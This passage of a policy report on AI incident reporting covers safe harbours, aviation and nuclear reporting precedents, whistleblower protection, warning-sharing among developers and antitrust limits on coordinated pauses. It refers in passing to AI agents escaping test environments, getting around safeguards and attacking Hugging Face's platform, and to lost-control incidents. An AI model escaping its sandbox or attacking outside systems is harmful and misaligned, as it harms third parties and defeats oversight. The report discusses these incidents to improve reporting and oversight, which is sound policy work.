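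Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is a particular risk in AI because so many experts work for the companies or may hope to. Mehta suggests a waiting period before officials can join an AI company, publication of their private meetings, and enough in-house expertise to check what companies tell them. The waiting period could make recruitment harder, since some experts may not accept a government job that delays their return to industry.

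Politicians may also interfere with a receiving body. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the connection might bring the centre more influence and money. The evidence is thin, but CAISSI could ease the concern by resuming publication of its research.

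Governments can also retaliate against the companies that report to them. Faegre Drinker reports that a federal court ruled in August 2026 that the Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on keeping its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The court paused its ruling for seven days to let the government appeal. A company in that position might well hesitate to give the same government a candid account of its failures.

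Mehta argues that AI governance proposals rarely address this danger. He wants the law to limit what officials may do with reports and to penalise other uses. He would also give companies and civil society seats on an oversight board, let companies challenge some decisions in court, and have the scheme expire unless legislators renew it. But the expiry date could undermine early warning, because finding patterns takes years of comparable reports and a lapse would interrupt them. Regular independent reviews would give legislators a similar chance to correct abuses without that risk.

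### Silence after receipt

A receiving body can also fail by acting slowly on a report, as Services Australia did with OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. O'Brien and colleagues warn that someone who finds a dangerous capability but has no trusted channel for reporting it may go public too early, which could alert attackers.

A reporting law should set deadlines for the authority as well as the developer. The authority could have a day to acknowledge each report and a week to assign an urgency level, with a much shorter limit for emergencies. It would tell the developer its decision and record its reasons. Every quarter, it would publish how many reports it had received at each urgency level and how long its decisions had taken. These figures would show any backlog without exposing companies' secrets.

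Mehta also proposes exercises in which officials and companies respond to staged incidents, such as an insider stealing a model, while observers measure how long the officials take to assess the report. New York's office could run one before it receives its first real report.

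## Protecting companies and employees who report

The most useful information in an incident report may also be the most damaging to the company that wrote it. For example, "Staff saw the same behaviour in May and let the tests continue" would prompt other developers to recheck their own alerts, but it would also help a plaintiff prove negligence. According to Hoefer, a candid report may contain what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. A prosecutor would want the same information, and a rival could show it to customers.

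In California's suit against OpenAI, for example, the state says its figure of more than 80 lost-control incidents came from OpenAI. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over its claims about ChatGPT's safety, and that Texas did so nine days later. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that US senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, to give them more reason to prevent attacks. Such liability would probably have that effect, but it would also give them more reason not to disclose the attacks they failed to prevent.

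Suppose an incident would cost a company $10 million in fines and lawsuits if outsiders learned of it, and has a 20% chance of coming out if the company conceals it. Concealing it then costs $2 million on average, while reporting it costs $10 million. Halving the cost for companies that report would only reduce it to $5 million. For reporting to be cheaper, the discount has to exceed the chance that concealment succeeds, which here is 80%. Penalties for concealment would lower the discount needed. But outsiders are least likely to discover near misses inside a company's own network, so companies need the strongest incentive to report those.

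### What a law can offer

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used against the company or person who made it, or will be used only in limited ways. Drafters can choose among several protections, each with a different downside for the public.

| Protection | What the reporter gains | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Officials share the report only with those who need it | Users and possible victims may not hear of a danger |
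| Exemption from public-records law | Journalists and rivals can't get the report by asking for it | Outsiders can't check how officials handled it |
| Bar on use in enforcement | Officials can't build a case on the report | They may know of a violation and be unable to prove it |
| Reduced penalty | A smaller fine for reporting promptly | Some deterrence |
| Immunity | No penalty, and in the broadest form no damages to pay | Most of the deterrence, and perhaps compensation for victims |

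New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Such an exemption doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to give its own copy of a report to a plaintiff.

CIRCIA, the 2022 federal law on cyber incidents, gives companies more protection. Nobody may use a company's report, or papers written only to prepare it, as evidence in court or demand them in a lawsuit. Agencies generally can't base enforcement on information they obtained solely from a report. Victims who sue can still obtain the original logs and emails to prove their case, if the company has kept them. This seems the best compromise for AI too, provided that the law also requires companies to preserve evidence.

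A narrower bar would let officials use a report to stop a danger but not to seek penalties. A June 2026 amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) could serve as a model. Under its terms, information submitted to the attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission could be "used solely for the purpose of" a subsection on injunctions, and the agencies would have to withhold it from the public. Under a similar rule, an AI authority could use a report to ask a court to halt a test, but it would need other evidence to seek a fine.

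Full immunity is much harder to justify. If it covered damages, a company in Hugging Face's position would have to pay for an attack that someone else's agents carried out.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

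The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year and promised limited immunity. Pilots were still reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form that has the reporter's name on it, stamped with the date, and remove identifying details before adding the account to a public database. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if:

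- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it
- the violation was unintended
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years

The FAA also may not use the reports themselves for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes on accident and crime reports with the names attached. Pilots therefore get confidentiality, a waived penalty and protection from the FAA using their reports against them, but private parties can still sue them.

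NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It has sent thousands of alerts to the FAA, airports and manufacturers about hazards such as misleading charts, confusing runway markings and faulty equipment.

The reports can't show how often something happens, because people choose whether to file, those who fear a suspension have an extra reason to, and NASA does not verify most accounts. If reports of pilots lining up with the wrong runway rose by half in a year, the cause might be more mistakes or a newsletter article on the subject. Nor can anyone say how many crashes the system has prevented, since flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons.

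Danish air traffic control offers better evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected people who reported from punishment except in cases such as gross negligence. In the first year, the Danish air traffic control company Naviair received 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase came from types of event that controllers had not previously reported. A fairer comparison is reports of aircraft passing too close together, which rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The law also punished failure to report, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone, but it shows that a duty to report can work alongside a safe harbour.

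### From pilots to AI companies

Removing names protects people who report to the aviation system because each is one of tens of thousands, but it would not protect a dozen AI developers. If NASA removed OpenAI's name from an account of 700 agents attacking a platform for AI models, anyone who followed the industry would still know whose agents they were. An authority could disguise a minor incident more easily, by describing only the safeguard that failed and how the agents got around it.

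An AI company also faces threats that no single agency can remove. A pilot's main fear is losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. A company has to worry about state attorneys general, private plaintiffs, customers and investors. Congress could restrain the attorneys general and plaintiffs, but customers and investors could still leave. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to want hazards fixed because they are on board, while a company bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

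Keeping the body that receives reports separate from the body that enforces the law would work well for AI too. The Trump administration has done roughly the opposite. At its October meeting, the Super Intelligence Force began work on a reporting process and agreed to set up a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. In November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will recommend enforcement priorities and act as the department's main contact with the Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the department's task force as meant to prevent misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and companies that break the law. A developer's lawyers would want to know whether one task force would pass its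 report to the other.

### The liability advice of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to treat companies more leniently after cyber incidents. Press accounts differ on which companies it meant.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report about a US recommendation meant to get AI companies to report serious security incidents. The report's source, an unnamed official, said agencies should limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, because their old standards for taking action may be out of date and may deter companies from sharing information.

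In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller describes relief for companies whose defences AI overwhelms. The statement he quotes refers to victims of attacks, "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". CNA, relying on an administration spokesperson, also distinguishes between potential victims and AI developers. It reports that the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, and separately discussed standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

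The advice therefore most likely covers companies that suffer AI-powered attacks, including AI companies when they are the victims. If so, it would have helped Hugging Face in July but not OpenAI.

According to Shorouk News, Bloomberg presented the advice as a move from threats to incentives, because in October, a month earlier, the Force had warned developers to report incidents or face unspecified consequences. If the relief is for victims, the change is smaller than that, because the warning still stands and developers have been offered nothing in return for reporting.

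Advice to federal agencies doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs either. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting. A company that confesses in the eleventh month would also have to trust that the policy will last until its case closes. Statutory protection can lapse too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies when they share cyber threat information, was due to expire in December.

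### Whether a safe harbour excuses negligence

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. One objection is that a careless company could escape the consequences of its conduct by filing a report.

This has happened in aviation. Besides the system for individuals, the FAA runs the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program for airlines. An airline that reports its own violation before the FAA finds it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause normally pays no fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It should have grounded the planes, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them, and they made about 1,450 more flights. Several had cracks. Two FAA inspectors who had objected took the matter to Congress, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

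The programme's rules were sensible, but the airline didn't meet the condition that it stop the violation, and the supervisor didn't enforce it. GovAI proposes two other measures that would make this kind of failure less likely: independent investigations of serious incidents, and checks that developers have made the changes they planned.

A pilot could begin with near misses and other incidents that harmed nobody. The public would give up very little, because current law does not require companies to report most of these incidents, and they would probably never lead to a fine. The safe harbour should exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, late reports and repeats of a kind of failure the company had promised to fix. Victims should keep their right to damages. After two years, the authority could check how many of the incidents that became public by other routes had already been reported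 to it in confidence. If almost none had, the safe harbour would have achieved very little.

Outside researchers need a different safe harbour. Someone who probes a model for dangerous behaviour may break the company's terms of use and lose their account or face a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for third-party evaluators. The public gives up less by protecting an evaluator than by protecting a developer, because the evaluator did not create the danger. The protection should not cover a researcher who publishes instructions for a weapon.

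### Employees

Some of the best warnings could come from individual employees. The OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in late May could have alerted an outside authority well before the attack on Hugging Face. Engineers don't hold licences, so an agency can't encourage them to report by promising not to revoke one. The law has to protect their jobs, pay and shares instead.

Shares matter because they can be worth more than several years' salary. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI released former staff from these terms soon afterwards and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

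Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts. Few laws cover AI safety, so an engineer who reports something dangerous but legal may not be protected. The next table compares three attempts to fill this gap.

| | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority to act |
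| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in Congress) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or the employer |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learned of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the AI Office, and in some cases the public |

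California's law requires a large developer to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief its directors every quarter. In court, an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Employees need this legal protection because anonymity offers little when, say, only five people in the company knew about the problem.

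*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Earlier drafts also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risks, but the final version covers only employees with safety duties. A programmer without those duties who discovers a leak of model weights would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations of law.

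SB 53 might not have protected even a safety engineer who reported the signs of May 2026. The engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that there was a specific danger large enough to meet the act's threshold for catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI had broken the act, for instance by not following its own safety framework. Nobody had been hurt, and probably no one on the team was certain enough to meet that standard.

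The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with members of both parties, would fit that case better. It covers any "substantial and specific" danger, even if it isn't catastrophic, and counts a failure to respond as a reason to report. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it reached no decision within 180 days, go to a federal court. Companies could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights. But "substantial" is vague, so an engineer would still have to guess how a court might read it.

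The EU's AI Office opened an online whistleblowing channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity. The EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation has applied to reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. The directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give a substantive response within three months. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the channel, but EU law would probably be of little help if an American employer fired them for it.

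Companies can fairly object that staff might reveal trade secrets, or security weaknesses that attackers could use. That is a good reason to direct disclosures to an authority with secure systems. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who goes straight to the press.

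## Requiring developers to share warnings and coordinate

A report to an authority helps other AI companies only if they hear about it. The developer could tell them directly, but the three state laws don't require that, and developers usually have good commercial reasons not to.

### Why competitors stay silent

Suppose six companies test their agents in the same kind of software, and one of them finds that agents can escape from it. Telling the others would cost that company 5 (in millions of dollars, say) in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment. Each of its five rivals would save 3 by fixing the flaw before its own agents found it. The disclosure is therefore worth

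5 × 3 − 5 = 10

to the industry as a whole. But the company that makes it is 5 worse off, so it says nothing. If all six companies behave this way with one warning each, every company saves 5 and misses warnings worth 15. The true cost may be higher still, because anything that saves a rival money also makes it a stronger competitor.

A law can change this sum by fining companies that stay silent. The fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed 5, so if that chance is 20%, the fine must be more than 25. A law can also reduce what a company loses by disclosing, for instance by preventing the warning from being used in court. A company that would lose 1 instead of 5 still has no selfish reason to speak, but a little goodwill might be enough to persuade it.

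The last option is to make sharing a condition of membership in a group whose members warn one another. A member that shares one warning a year loses 5 by sharing it and gains 15 from the others' warnings. It could cheat by keeping its own warning secret, which saves 5. If the group expels cheats for a year, a cheat loses membership worth 10, so the threat deters cheating only if the group catches more than half of cheats. With a three-year expulsion, it needs to catch only about one in six. But expulsion leaves a careless company without warnings, which is bad for everyone near its agents. A law should therefore make membership compulsory and fine cheats instead of expelling them.

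The next table shows how much more the law has to do as companies move from exchanging warnings to deciding together what to build.

| What companies coordinate | Example | What the law has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | One company tells the others how its agents escaped | Require the exchange, protect it from lawsuits, and keep prices and release plans out of it |
| Safety standards | All test new models for hacking ability before release | Choose who writes the standards, and leave companies free to exceed them |
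| Pace | All stop training similar models when one model fails a test | Order the pause, or exempt the agreement from antitrust law |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main private channel for warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes. It covers:

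- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats to models, such as hackers who try to steal or manipulate them
- dangerous capabilities, including skill at cyber attacks and the ability to act autonomously

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests, safeguards or plans for handling incidents.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update, members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on biological and cyber requests that could serve good or bad ends. The update omits how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them and whether anyone acted on a particular one.

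The most detailed account of the channel's use concerns a commercial threat. In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect rivals, especially in China, that train cheap imitations on the outputs of American models. US officials have estimated that such copying costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. This case is little evidence of how well the channel would work for escaped agents, because a company protects its sales by reporting a copier but looks careless if it reports that its own agents escaped.

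The signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June 2026 would probably have fallen into the category of dangerous capabilities, but the agreement left OpenAI free to decide whether to share them. A warning shared through the Forum would not have reached Hugging Face, which isn't a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

The Frontier Model Forum would have developers share near misses through voluntary channels like its own. It argues that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The concern is reasonable, though an industry body could be expected to raise it. A law could address it by providing that a message to other developers cannot be used as evidence against its sender and does not by itself start the deadline for reporting to the regulator. The incident itself would remain reportable.

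A voluntary channel still leaves the company in example 5 worse off for warning others. The law could require a developer that discovers a method of escape to send the technical details to the other developers within 72 hours, through either a body like the Forum or a government clearinghouse. The developer would explain how the agents got out and how to stop them, but would not need to include who ignored which alert, since that belongs in the confidential report to the authority.

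### What competition law allows

Companies often cite antitrust law as a reason not to work together on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, as illegal "per se" and normally refuse to hear any justification for them.

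Exchanging safety warnings is the easiest kind of coordination to defend under antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) jointly stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk is that a warning may also reveal a developer's commercial plans. For example, "Our next model passed the hacking threshold last week" gives rivals information about a future product. An intermediary can reduce that risk by removing names, dates and release plans before passing the warning on.

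However, Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said in April 2026 that his team discussed information-sharing among AI companies every day and wanted to crack down on unlawful collaboration, but was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

EU law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and exchanges that restrict competition. The Commission treats exchanging future prices or production plans as one of the most serious violations, while sharing technical safety information normally raises no competition concerns. Companies can also defend a restriction by proving that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A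 company that violates Article 101 risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Common safety standards are usually lawful too, but they can be unlawful if companies also agree not to exceed them. In 2021 the European Commission penalised a group of German carmakers whose joint technical work on cleaning diesel exhaust was legal, but who had also agreed not to clean it better than the law required. The fines came to about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. AI developers could therefore agree to run a minimum set of tests, but not to limit themselves to that minimum.

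### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress has already removed much of the legal risk of sharing warnings about cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as the method an intruder used to get past a security control, with one another and with the government. They must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

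A company that follows these rules gets legal protections. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself, and the exchange does not violate antitrust law if its purpose is cybersecurity, though price-fixing and boycotts remain illegal. The government can't release the information under public-records law or use it to regulate the company's lawful activities. CNA adds that the Act protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules.

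The 2015 Act would probably cover a warning that agents had broken into servers through a particular flaw. A jailbreak that makes a model help with a weapon fits the definition less well, since nobody has necessarily attacked a computer system, and a test showing that a model can design a pathogen doesn't fit at all. An AI law could copy the Act's protections and extend them to warnings about dangerous capabilities and loss of control. It would also have to require sharing, which the Act leaves to each company.

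The Act's repeated expiry dates weaken it, because a company's lawyers can hardly build a permanent sharing system on protection that may disappear within weeks. The Act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, until Congress revived it. Faegre Drinker warned in early September 2026 that the protections would expire on 30 September unless Congress acted. Congress seems to have extended them briefly again, since CNA reported on 12 November that the Act was set to expire in December.

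### Proposals to slow down together

Warnings and standards may not be enough if every company fears that rivals will overtake it while it fixes a problem. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, called on all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to the fact that none could be confident the others would follow.

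Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more specific scheme the same year in *Coordinated pausing*. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
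4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The scheme ties a pause to evidence and gives it a way to end. But a developer that notifies the others reveals to every rival that the capability is within reach, and somebody has to decide which models are "similar". False alarms would also be much more disruptive. In the earlier example of 200 assessments, tests raised about twelve alarms a year, of which ten were false. If each alarm stopped the whole industry for a month, developers might do almost no training all year. Requiring a second test before the others have to stop would cut the number of industry-wide pauses to about two a year.

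In 2026 the idea gained support inside the companies. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 28 July employees of several laboratories published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

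The letter's signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them (Fortune, 2026). The letter did not ask for a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that OpenAI endorsed the effort and said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta was divided, with its chief scientist signing the letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

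Five state legislators who sponsored the Californian, New York and Illinois laws went further on 3 September. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the laboratories to establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The legislators wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. They did not propose what would trigger a slowdown, what would end it or who would settle disputes, although Anthropic had said a credible pause must specify these terms. They also did not mention antitrust law.

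Nine days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes its three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass set safety checks before its developer trained it further or released it. The companies might also limit computation or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step is coordination with other governments, including undemocratic ones.

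Zuckerberg disagreed that companies need to coordinate. According to Clubic, he argued that they already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That may be true of faults that customers notice, but most victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would not be customers of the company whose model helped cause it.

### Why an agreed slowdown is the hardest case

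An agreement to slow down is an agreement to limit output, and courts normally condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them. The table gives Felstead's assessment of the four versions of coordinated pausing.

| Version | How a pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
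| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to test, notify one another and pause | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which tells it when to pause | Considerable, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

A pause works better if companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish anyone who breaks the terms. Felstead points out that each of these steps is also evidence of an illegal agreement.

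A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Courts may treat frontier AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mainly on outsiders, but a company would have to spend years in court to find out. If it lost a private suit, it would pay three times the damages.

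Antitrust lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by how they described their plan. In his view, they could have described it as joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect.

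Four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Their main evidence is that leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published. This evidence looks weak, because courts require more than similar behaviour to prove a conspiracy. Amodei was also asking the government to make coordination lawful, which suggests that the companies had not yet agreed on the details. But even a weak case can discourage a company from talking to its rivals.

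### Routes around antitrust law

The safest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest option but the least likely in the near term.

Agency guidance would be quicker. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines could describe the kind of pause that the agencies would judge under the rule of reason, such as one triggered by an independent test and ending on a fixed date. But state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

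AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration reportedly dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

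Their suspicion is reasonable, because a few leading developers that are legally allowed to agree on how fast to develop AI could use that power to protect their position. An exemption should therefore cover only pauses that an outside evaluator triggers, and it should expire unless a regulator renews each pause. It should also be open to any developer that accepts the terms. Agreements on prices or customers should stay illegal.

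Two older routes to antitrust protection deserve more attention. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase medical supplies, so a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to produce less. States can also shield anticompetitive conduct from federal antitrust law if they clearly authorise and actively supervise it. The five legislators could try to write such a law for their pacing framework, although a state office with a few staff would struggle to supervise it properly.

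OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation to begin coordinating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He is right about sharing warnings and using outside evaluators. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, though only on models they had already released.

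### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The strongest precedent for compulsory sharing within an industry comes from nuclear power. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies' plants and spends roughly two weeks watching people work. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but for years its head announced them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so those with poorly graded plants heard their grades in front of their peers. The grades also affect what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer.

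INPO also studies unusual events at individual plants and sends the important lessons to every plant. The next inspection team then checks whether each plant has acted on them. The industry had no such system in 1977, when the engineer's warning about Davis-Besse stayed inside the manufacturer.

Even so, peer pressure needed a regulator's backing. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly told the Philadelphia Electric Company that it was running its Peach Bottom plant badly, but little changed. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that management was at fault, and the top executives left.

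Emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the Commission tightened its rules over the same period and companies improved their equipment. Despite peer inspection, neither INPO nor the Commission noticed acid eating through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse before workers found the hole in 2002.

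### Are AI companies hostages of each other?

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed INPO's influence to nuclear companies' belief that the public would blame all of them for the next accident. Each company therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Federal law also gives them a financial reason, because after a large accident every operator must help compensate the victims, up to a maximum of more than $150 million for each of its reactors.

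AI companies are partly in the same position. After one company's agents attacked Hugging Face, California responded by planning to widen the law for every developer. But California sued only OpenAI, and a customer who loses trust in one company can switch to another the same day. In the 1980s most nuclear companies were local monopolies, so they gained no customers when another company's plant closed. An AI company often gains from a rival's trouble, so it has less reason to help.

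Offshore drilling may be a closer comparison. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO, but noted that oil companies compete and guard their technology. The commission also wanted the institute to be independent of the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that group. AI companies could likewise create a weak body and present it as a strong one.

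Some parts of INPO's model would also need to change. An engineer from OpenAI could not spend two weeks inside Anthropic without learning trade secrets, so independent evaluators would have to replace the peer reviewers. No American regulator has a power over AI developers like the one the Commission used at Peach Bottom, so if a company ignored an evaluator's advice, the evaluator could not ask a regulator to step in.

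A law could give AI companies a financial reason to warn each other by requiring them to pay jointly for a catastrophe that any of them causes. Suppose the six companies in the first example shared all such losses equally. The company that discovered the flaw would then gain 2.5 from warning the others, a sixth of the 15 it saves them, but the warning would still cost it 5. If legal protection also cut that cost to 2, the company would gain overall by giving the warning. A shared fund makes careful companies pay for careless ones, so each company's contribution should depend on how evaluators rate its safety, much as INPO's grades affect insurance costs.

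## Linking warnings to a required response

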